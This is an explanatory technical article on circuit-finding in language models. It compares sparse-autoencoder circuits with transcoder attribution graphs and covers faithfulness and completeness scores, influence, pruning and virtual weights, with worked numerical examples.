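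$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = \sum_n (e \cdot o_n)\,\sigma'_n(x)\,(w_n \cdot d),$$

where $\sigma'_n(x)$ is the slope of neuron $n$'s nonlinear function on this input. The dot products are fixed once training ends, but the slopes depend on everything else in the MLP's input, and the sum runs over every neuron.

An example with two neurons shows the consequence. Neuron 1 outputs the first entry of the MLP's input, and neuron 2 outputs the sum of the two entries minus 4. Each neuron outputs zero if its value would be negative. The later feature's activation is neuron 1's output minus 1.5 times neuron 2's. The earlier feature writes the first entry and has an activation of 2 on both prompts.

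| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Outputs of neurons 1 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Later feature's activation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rate of change with the earlier feature | 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Earlier activation × rate | 2 | −1 |

The earlier feature appears to support the later one on prompt P and suppress it on prompt Q, so the average over the two prompts, 0.5, describes neither. The sign on Q is also misleading, because the linear estimate predicts that removing the earlier feature would raise the later one from 0.5 to 1.5. The later feature instead falls to zero, because neuron 2 switches off as the earlier feature is removed.

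Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda raise this as their main objection to SAE circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active without it on other prompts. With transcoders, the corresponding connection is a fixed number.

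Some SAE edges avoid this problem. If SAEs cover the residual stream and a layer's attention and MLP outputs, and the method holds those outputs fixed, an edge from one residual-stream feature to the next passes only through an addition. Whenever the later feature is active, the edge's rate of change is a single dot product between the two features' directions. But such an edge mostly describes information persisting in the stream, and the edges that describe computation go through the MLP or attention.

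### How well do the circuits reproduce the model?

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with the earlier noun. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value at that token position, and scored the circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

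where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 2/4 = 0.5. The test prompts contained different words from those used to find the circuits. Since early features tend to respond to specific words, the researchers left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation.

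In circuits of features, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of the behaviour with neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. This gap probably exaggerates the advantage of features, because Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of a hookpoint as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, which have no nonlinearity of their own. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B.

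Error nodes also make the feature circuits look smaller than they are, because each one counts as a single node even though it is a whole vector that can carry any amount of information. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors together did limited damage, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach.

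The Pythia SAEs show that variance explained doesn't predict this difference. The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction loss when one SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

| Hookpoint | Variance explained, by layer | Increase in loss, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |

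Residual-stream errors again do the most harm, as McDougall and colleagues found in Gemma 3. Removing all the residual-stream error nodes at once does even more harm, because information must then pass through an SAE's reconstruction at every layer.

The hand-labelled circuits reproduce much less of the behaviour. To keep the labelling manageable for sentences like "The girl that the teachers see", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until Pythia's circuit had 86 nodes and Gemma's had 223. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means they recover only about a fifth of the behaviour. They still suggest a clear account, which may be correct. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect where the relative clause ends and help to bring the subject's number to that point. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout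 a plural noun phrase.

Faithfulness doesn't test a circuit's edges. The ablation removes only nodes, so two circuits with the same nodes and completely different edges get the same score.

Marks and colleagues also report "completeness", which they measure as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. The ideal value is 0, since the rest of the model should fail without the circuit. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, even with all the errors left in place, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. For attribution graphs, which are built from transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues instead use "completeness" to mean the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Its ideal value is 1. A circuit made mostly of error nodes could do well on the measure of Marks and colleagues,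 because removing the circuit would remove those errors too, but it would do badly on that of Ameisen and colleagues.

### Using a circuit to change a model

A more practical test is whether a person can read a circuit and predict the effect of removing some of its features. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They found the features that contributed to each classifier's accuracy, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, and read examples of text that activated each one. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, mostly because they concerned gender, and set those features to zero.

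The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. For gender, 50% accuracy is chance, which means that the classifier's predictions no longer correlate with gender.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
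| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons removed, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

This is better evidence for the labels than an interpretability score, because the labels led to a correct prediction about a change in behaviour. The test was an easy one, though, because gender has obvious signs in text, such as names and pronouns, and the test required judging each feature separately rather than how features interact. In Gemma, the researchers also left alone some features that are active mainly on the start-of-text marker, which nobody could interpret but which can have large effects on the output.

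Marks and colleagues also ran the method on thousands of behaviours that they found by clustering text according to Pythia's internal state. In one cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit for this cluster had two mechanisms. Some features promote "to" after words that often take an infinitive, as in "asked to", and another feature promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "direct the user to". A researcher reading only the text could easily have missed the two mechanisms, because the examples look alike.

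### What do the errors contain?

An error node shows where the explanation is incomplete, but not what is missing. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues noted that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits found with better SAEs. That would be expected if errors mainly contained features the dictionary hadn't learned yet, in which case better training would gradually remove the errors.

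*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that unlearned features account for all of the error. It splits the error into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. When new SAEs were trained on each part of the error from a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable features. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features. A larger dictionary might therefore recover much of the linear part but leave the rest.

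Researchers often call what a dictionary leaves out "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that they use the term for several different quantities. Some measure the activation variance that the dictionary misses, some measure the share of influence that passes through error nodes, and others count the prompts for which they found an explanation satisfying. A low value on one of these measures doesn't imply a low value on the others.

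### SAE attribution since 2025

More recent work has improved the estimates without changing the dictionaries. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes an output score back through a network using set rules for each type of layer. On indirect object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, its estimates matched exact patching better than those from attribution patching did. On SAE circuits, it was about as faithful as integrated gradients without the extra computation. Anything the SAE fails to represent still ends up in an error node, however accurate the estimates are.

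There are practical reasons to keep using SAEs. They can cover attention outputs and the residual stream, which an MLP transcoder can't, and they leave the model's own layers in place, so the circuit doesn't depend on how well a substitute approximates them. Some releases also include no other dictionaries. Qwen-Scope, for example, has only residual-stream SAEs. With those, an edge from one layer to the next passes through a whole attention layer and MLP, with no features in between to show what either did.

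## How do transcoders make attribution between features linear?

In SAE circuits, edges through an MLP depend on neuron slopes that change from prompt to prompt. Transcoders take the neurons out of the path. An earlier feature affects a transcoder feature, which writes to the residual stream, and later features read from the stream. If attention patterns and normalization stay fixed, one feature's output affects the next feature's input only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

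### The edge between two features

Let $s$ be a feature in one layer's transcoder and $t$ a feature in the transcoder of a later layer $l'$. Before it applies its activation function, feature $t$ computes a number called its pre-activation,

$$p_t = u_t \cdot x^{(l')} + b_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the direction it reads along. Leaving out attention and normalization for now, the MLP's input $x^{(l')}$ is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier MLPs. Each of those outputs is the sum of what the transcoder's features write, a constant, and the reconstruction error. Substituting this sum gives

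$$p_t = u_t \cdot r^{(0)} + \sum_s z_s\,(d_s \cdot u_t) + \sum_{l<l'} u_t \cdot \varepsilon^{(l)} + \text{constant},$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $d_s$ is the direction that feature $s$ writes. Feature $s$ accounts for exactly one term, and that term is its edge to $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,(d_s \cdot u_t).$$

The main result of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* is that the attribution from one transcoder feature to a later one equals the source feature's activation $z_s$ times the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model.

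Suppose the transcoder for the two-neuron MLP from the discussion of SAE circuits has learned one feature for each neuron. F1 reads the first entry of the input, and F2 reads the sum of the two entries and has a bias of −4. The MLP's input is (2, 0) on prompt P and (2, 3) on prompt Q, and the earlier feature supplies the 2 on both prompts.

| Connection | Weight | Edge on P | Edge on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
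| Earlier feature → F1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier feature → F2 | 1 | none, F2 is inactive | 2 |
| F1 → later feature | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| F2 → later feature | −1.5 | none, F2 is inactive | −1.5 |

With SAEs, the earlier feature seemed to support the later one on P and suppress it on Q. With transcoders, all four weights are the same on both prompts. The results differ because F2 is active on Q, and F2 is active because something else wrote a 3 into the second entry. A researcher can look up the source of that 3.

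However, an edge is exact only up to the target's pre-activation, so multiplying edges along a path still gives a linear estimate. On Q, this estimate is that removing the earlier feature would lower the later one by 2 through F1 and raise it by 3 through F2, the same wrong estimate as before. Recomputing the features gives the right answer because F2 then switches off.

### Paths through attention and normalization

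A feature can also affect features on later tokens through attention heads. Suppose a head gives weight $\alpha$ to the source token when it computes its output for the target token. It multiplies what it finds there by a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. Through this head, feature $s$ contributes

$$z_s\,\alpha\,\big(u_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_s\big)$$

to the pre-activation of $t$. With an activation of 3, an attention weight of 0.4 and a value of 0.5 for the last factor, the contribution is 0.6.

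However, $\alpha$ is computed by comparing the two tokens' streams, so it depends nonlinearly on the features. The standard solution is to record $\alpha$ on the prompt and treat it as a constant. An edge then shows what information the head moved but not why the head attended to that token. A later section discusses the consequences of this omission. Normalization is also held fixed. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replace it with multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after the normalization step.

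Between two features there are usually many paths. At every layer, information can stay in its token's stream or pass through any head, and each choice multiplies it by a matrix. Adding up all the paths gives one matrix $J$, and the full edge for a PLT is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, u_t^{\top} J\, d_s.$$

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) applies this formula to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, so some edges start from pieces of an image.

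The model's weights determine what a path within one token's stream contributes to this edge, except for the source's activation and a normalization factor. The contribution of a path through attention also depends on the attention pattern for that prompt. Each path's contribution can therefore be split into a fixed part and a prompt-dependent part, but the edge as a whole mixes them.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass from a target's input computes the edges from all earlier nodes at once, so in practice nobody lists the paths. The pass carries $u_t$ back through the model, and the dot product of the resulting gradient with each feature's decoder vector gives that feature's weight. The software blocks gradients at the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. Blocking them at the MLP outputs distinguishes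 this method from the SAE method. Without that block, the pass would continue into the original neurons and pick up their slopes again.

Linearity also limits what a single feature can detect. Suppose the two numbers in an addition problem sit on different tokens, and each contributes separately to a feature's pre-activation on the "=" token. Write $p(1,4)$ for that pre-activation on the problem 1 + 4. Then

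$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature has no other threshold and is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59. Some features respond to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these feed features for sums ending in 5.

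### Edges from a cross-layer feature

A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge adds up everything it writes before the target reads:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1} u_t^{\top} J^{(l)}\, d_s^{(l)}.$$

$l_s$ and $l_t$ are the layers where the two features read, $d_s^{(l)}$ is the vector that $s$ writes into layer $l$'s MLP output, and $J^{(l)}$ covers the paths from that output to the target. The sum stops at $l_t - 1$ because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP adds to it.

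The CLT feature from earlier has an activation of 2 and writes along (0, 0, 1) in layer 1 and (0, 0.5, 0) in layer 2. Suppose a target feature in layer 3 on the same token has the encoder direction (0, 2, 1). Ignoring attention, each write has a dot product of 1 with that direction, so the weight is 2, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge of 4. A target in layer 2 with the same encoder direction would receive only the layer 1 write, so its edge would be 2.

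The graph shows only the total effect, 4. It doesn't show that half of this effect arrives through the reconstruction of layer 2's MLP, whose output in the original model might have depended on what layer 1 did. A PLT graph would have to represent layer 2's contribution with a separate feature or leave it in the error.

### The local replacement model

The formulas so far describe a modified model, which can be built in two stages. The first stage is the replacement model, which is the original model with the transcoders' reconstructions in place of every MLP, while attention and normalization run as usual. Its errors build up because each transcoder reads a residual stream that earlier reconstruction errors have distorted. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of their test prompts,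 which included only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Replacing MLPs with transcoders can lose information, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda show with a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small that distinguishes two uses of "caught". The feature's activation is 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the two values became 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the distinction disappeared.

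The second stage makes the replacement model agree with the original on one chosen prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Compute the transcoder features from the recorded inputs, and compute each MLP's reconstruction from those features.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the recorded MLP output. This gives one error vector for every layer and token.
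4. Replace each MLP with its transcoder and add the recorded error to the transcoder's output as a constant.
5. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

The result is the local replacement model. The only nonlinear functions left in it are the activation functions of the features.

The local model's outputs match the original model's exactly. Both models start from the same embeddings. The local model uses the recorded attention pattern, so its attention output in the first layer is also the same, and the first MLP's input matches the recorded one. Step 3 defined the error so that the transcoder's output plus the error equals the original MLP output. The stream leaving the first layer is therefore identical, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

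None of this depends on the dictionary's quality. A transcoder with no active features would pass the test, because the error would contain the whole MLP output. For "caught", adding the errors back would restore the original activations, but part of the difference between the two sentences would come from error nodes.

A transcoder with little or no error on one input can still differ from the MLP when that input changes. The earlier transcoder feature read along (0, 2, 0), while the MLP copied the first entry, yet both produced (0, 0, 2) on the input (2, 1, 0). On (3, 1, 0), the MLP produces (0, 0, 3), while the transcoder still produces (0, 0, 2). Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They call how well the local model matches the original model after a perturbation its mechanistic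 faithfulness, which researchers have to measure separately.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph lists all the edges of the local replacement model for one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- one embedding node for each token of the prompt;
- one feature node for each active feature on each token, so a feature that is active on two tokens appears twice;
- one error node for each layer and token;
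- one logit node for each output that the researcher wants to explain.

Edges run only from embeddings, features and errors to features and logits. If the dictionaries have no biases, a node's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, which Yang and colleagues write as $p_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$. Biases such as F2's −4 add a constant to the sum. (Ameisen and colleagues' version of the formula sums the weights without the source activations, which doesn't fit their own definition of an edge.)

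The software from Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. It can also explain a difference between two logits, which is closer to the contrast between "is" and "are" in SAE circuits. Unlike the SAE method, it needs only one prompt.

One real graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed features that promote "DAG". Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, which passes through attention but no further MLP. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

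Inactive features don't appear in the graph, even when their inactivity matters. On prompt P in the table above, F2 is missing, so the graph doesn't show that a 3 in the second entry would have changed the result. Ameisen and colleagues found a more important case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features that would make the model decline to answer. To explain why the model answered, a researcher has to suspect that the suppressed features exist and add them to the graph by hand. The researcher can look for candidates by running a similar prompt that activates them, such as one with an invented name.

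### Influence

Two features with equally strong outgoing edges can matter very differently to the output, depending on where those edges lead. Influence measures a node's effect over all paths. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their sum:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}.$$

Each entry is now the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. In matrix form,

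$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The first term counts paths with one edge, the second counts paths with two, and so on. The series ends because edges only run forwards. When a graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on each logit, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

An invented graph with two features makes the calculation concrete. Its shares are:

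| Node | From embeddings | From A | From B | From errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| Logit | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Feature B's only path to the logit is its direct edge of 0.6, so its influence is 0.6. Feature A has a direct edge of 0.3 and a path through B with strength 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so its influence is also 0.6.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

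Every path into the logit starts at an embedding or an error, because these are the only nodes with no inputs. Their influences therefore add up to 1. The replacement score is the part that starts at embeddings. In the example there are three such paths:

- embeddings → A → logit: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- embeddings → B → logit: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- embeddings → A → B → logit: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The replacement score is their sum, 0.60. The other 0.40 starts at errors: 0.1 directly, 0.12 through A and 0.18 through B.

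The completeness score looks at one step at a time. The shares of input that don't come from errors are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for the logit, and the score is their average, weighted by influence on the logit. Zhuo and colleagues include the logit itself at weight 1, which gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.6 + 0.6} = \frac{1.8}{2.2} \approx 0.82.$$

Averaging over A and B alone would give 0.75, so a comparison between papers requires the same convention.

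Completeness is higher here because the replacement score excludes every path that traces back to an error, so the effect of errors compounds with path length. If every node took 10% of its input from errors, completeness would be 0.9 at any graph depth. The replacement score would be 0.9 for paths with one edge into a logit, 0.81 for paths with two edges and about 0.59 for paths with five. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores if one gives longer paths, which matters when comparing CLTs with PLTs.

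Both scores are computed from the graph alone, without experiments on the original model. The transcoder feature that read the wrong entry of (2, 1, 0) had no error, so it would count as a perfect explanation of that MLP. A dictionary with one feature for every neuron would reproduce each MLP exactly and get 1 on both scores, but its graph would be enormous and most of its nodes would be hard to label. The scores are therefore informative only alongside the number of active features, and neither measures whether a person can understand the features.

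Using absolute values can also understate the error's contribution. Suppose a logit receives 10 from one feature, −9 from another and 1 from an error. The error's share of the absolute total is 1/20, or 5%, but the logit's net input is only 2, and the error supplies half of it.

### Average path length

The same products give the average path length from the embeddings to the output, a rough measure of how many steps a reader has to follow. In the example, the two paths with two edges have a combined strength of 0.36, and the path with three edges has a strength of 0.24. The weighted average is

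$$\frac{0.36 \times 2 + 0.24 \times 3}{0.60} = 2.4.$$

Ameisen and colleagues also plot the share of influence that arrives within a given number of edges. In this example, the share would be 60% within two edges and 100% within three. They divide by the total influence of the embeddings, which is the replacement score, so paths that start at errors don't count.

A worse dictionary can therefore have shorter paths. Suppose the dictionary in the example stops capturing the link from A to B, so the 0.5 that B received from A becomes error. The three-edge path disappears, the average path length falls to exactly 2, and the replacement score falls from 0.60 to 0.36. Path length therefore needs to be read alongside the replacement score. In the measurements of Ameisen and colleagues, CLT graphs have shorter paths than PLT graphs but also higher replacement scores, so missing links of this kind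 are unlikely to be the main reason for the shorter paths.

### Pruning

A dictionary with about a hundred active features per token produces more edges than anyone can read, up to millions even for a short prompt. Computing them is also slow, because each target needs its own backward pass and the number of active features grows with prompt length. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the logits and trace back only from the nodes that look most influential so far, treating unexplored nodes as errors.

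Pruning then reduces the graph in two steps. The first ranks all nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. The second scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score. In the example, the edge from A to B scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. With these settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

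A simpler rule is to drop every edge below a fixed size, as Yang and colleagues do. This keeps strong edges into features that have no effect on the output, and can cut weak edges on important paths.

To measure what pruning costs, Ameisen and colleagues count every removed node as an error and compute the scores again. Removing B from the example would lower the replacement score from 0.60 to 0.24 and completeness from 0.82 to 0.42. For a prompt with another acronym, they got:

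| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned graph is usually still too large to take in, and longer prompts can leave hundreds of nodes. To make the diagrams in papers, a researcher merges similar features into groups called supernodes and picks the interesting ones. The "DAG" graph, for example, has three features for the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and merging them loses little because all three feed the same later features. But Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic way of grouping that worked well enough, and they deliberately didn't score the final diagrams. A completeness of 0.70 therefore applies to the 55-node graph, and the diagram readers see accounts for less.

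### Why weights over all prompts are harder to read

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but the dot product $d_s \cdot u_t$ in an edge is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this dot product a virtual weight. For a CLT, it is the dot product of $u_t$ with the sum of the vectors that $s$ writes before $t$ reads. A complete table of virtual weights would describe how features interact in general, at least within a single token's stream.

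These weights can help identify what a feature detects. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda multiplied one early feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could infer without looking at any text that the feature probably detects surnames, many of them Polish. They then tried to identify features in layer 8 without reading the prompts, using only weights and the activations of other features. For one feature, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses. They guessed that it detected semicolons in lists of citations, and the text that activated it most confirmed this. For another, the connections led back to words such as "estimated" and "total", and their guess was wrong.

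The main obstacle is interference. A dictionary has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and almost every pair of features has some virtual weight. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is. A graph for one prompt leaves out most of these connections because it contains only active features, but a table over all prompts includes them all.

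Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no apparent relation to games. The researchers then sampled 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checked whether connected features were active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial share joined features that were never active together. Some of those pairs might be active together in other text, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

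One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{s\to t},$$

where $V_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight and the averages run over many tokens. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active.

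Suppose feature $t$ has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four tokens:

| Source | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight to $t$ | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

For $s_2$, the average of $z_t z_s$ is 8/4 = 2 and the average of $z_t$ is 1, so its TWERA is (2/1) × 0.5 = 1. The source with the larger weight has a TWERA of 0 because it is never active together with $t$. For the game feature, ranking connections by TWERA brought up many more that made sense.

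The correction also removes some connections that matter. If the weight of $s_1$ were −2, $s_1$ might be the reason $t$ is inactive on the first two tokens, but its TWERA would still be 0. TWERA therefore can't distinguish a feature that always suppresses its target from one that has no effect. The ranking also depends heavily on which features occur together, so some connections with tiny weights rank near the top. TWERA covers only the path within one token's stream, since any path through attention would need the attention weights of a particular prompt.

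Restricting the kind of text works better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, so they didn't have to guess its meaning from examples. Most of the virtual weights between these features were then easy to interpret. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for sums ending in 5 received input from the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as they do in the graph for 36 + 59. They also received input from a feature for endings 7 and 8, which that prompt doesn't use.

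## Do transcoders give better features than sparse autoencoders?

The fixed weights between transcoder features follow from where a transcoder reads and writes, so even a badly trained transcoder has them. They are therefore not evidence that transcoder features are easier to interpret than SAE features, or closer to what the MLP computes. Researchers have tested those claims separately, with mixed results.

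### The first comparison

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda ran the first direct test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input. They chose an SAE on the input because a transcoder's encoder also takes that input, and a feature's activations depend only on its encoder. They then shuffled the features and judged each one by reading the passages on which it was most active, without knowing which dictionary it came from until they had judged all 100.

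| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE on MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to one token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance. The gap is larger in the last row, which counts some of the features in the first. Of the interpretable transcoder features, 15% did not depend on context, compared with 42% of the SAE ones. One possible reason is that an SAE on the MLP's input has to reconstruct everything there, including the current token, whether or not the MLP uses it.

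To compare reconstruction, they switched to SAEs on the MLP's output and used three models: GPT-2 small at layer 8, and Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at layer 15. For each model, they trained several dictionaries of both types with different sparsity penalties and measured the model's prediction loss with each dictionary inserted. At equal L0 in that layer, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

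They also applied a transcoder to a known behaviour of GPT-2 small. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model assigns more probability to endings above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 produces much of this effect. On 100 prompts of this form, the researchers kept the transcoder features whose activations varied most, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. They then did the same with the MLP's neurons.

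With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the logits of all the years about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder didn't fully match the original model. But its most variable features were simple to describe. Each was active on years in a certain range and promoted the years after them. This is evidence for transcoder features over neurons, but the comparison didn't include SAE features.

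### Interpretability scores and skip connections

Paulo and colleagues used automated scores to compare SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders, varying both the number of features and the number active at once. They averaged the scores from two tests. In detection, a language model gets a description of a feature and picks out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words activate the feature.

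Transcoders of both kinds generally scored higher than SAEs with the same number of features and the same reconstruction loss. A description based on a feature's strongest examples often stops fitting when the feature is only weakly active, but transcoder descriptions lost accuracy more slowly as activation weakened. This matters for attribution because a graph includes features at whatever strength they have on the prompt.

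A high score still doesn't show that the network uses a feature, as Shi and colleagues point out.

Skip connections mainly help reconstruction. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which reviews the results of Paulo and colleagues, ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and adding a skip connection fixes this. Skip transcoders also still have higher average interpretability scores than SAEs.

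However, a lower reconstruction error doesn't always make a better replacement for the MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) replaced MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with their most active neurons and a trained linear correction. Adding further terms, such as a skip path, lowered the FVU but didn't bring the model's predictions closer to the original ones. They tested neurons instead of transcoder features, but a skip transcoder could have the same problem.

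### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison between a transcoder and an SAE requires both to reconstruct the same target, so the closest match for a transcoder is an SAE on the same MLP's output. In the running example, the MLP adds (0, 0, 2) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1, 2). Suppose that an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder are both off by 0.5 in the third entry. The squared error of 0.25 is 2.8% of the stream's squared length but 6.25% of the MLP output's, so the SAE looks more than twice as good even though the errors are identical.

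SAEs and transcoders still have different tasks, because only the SAE receives the vector it has to produce. The original MLP keeps running when an SAE is spliced in, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation. If the two raise the model's loss by the same amount, the transcoder has therefore done more.

The dictionaries should also have the same number of features, the same L0 and training settings that suit both. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) came close to this on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images by removing noise in several steps. The layers they studied keep separate streams for the text prompt and the image. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs for each stream, with identical architectures and training setups but different sparsity penalties. Each dictionary had 49,152 features and targeted the MLP's output.

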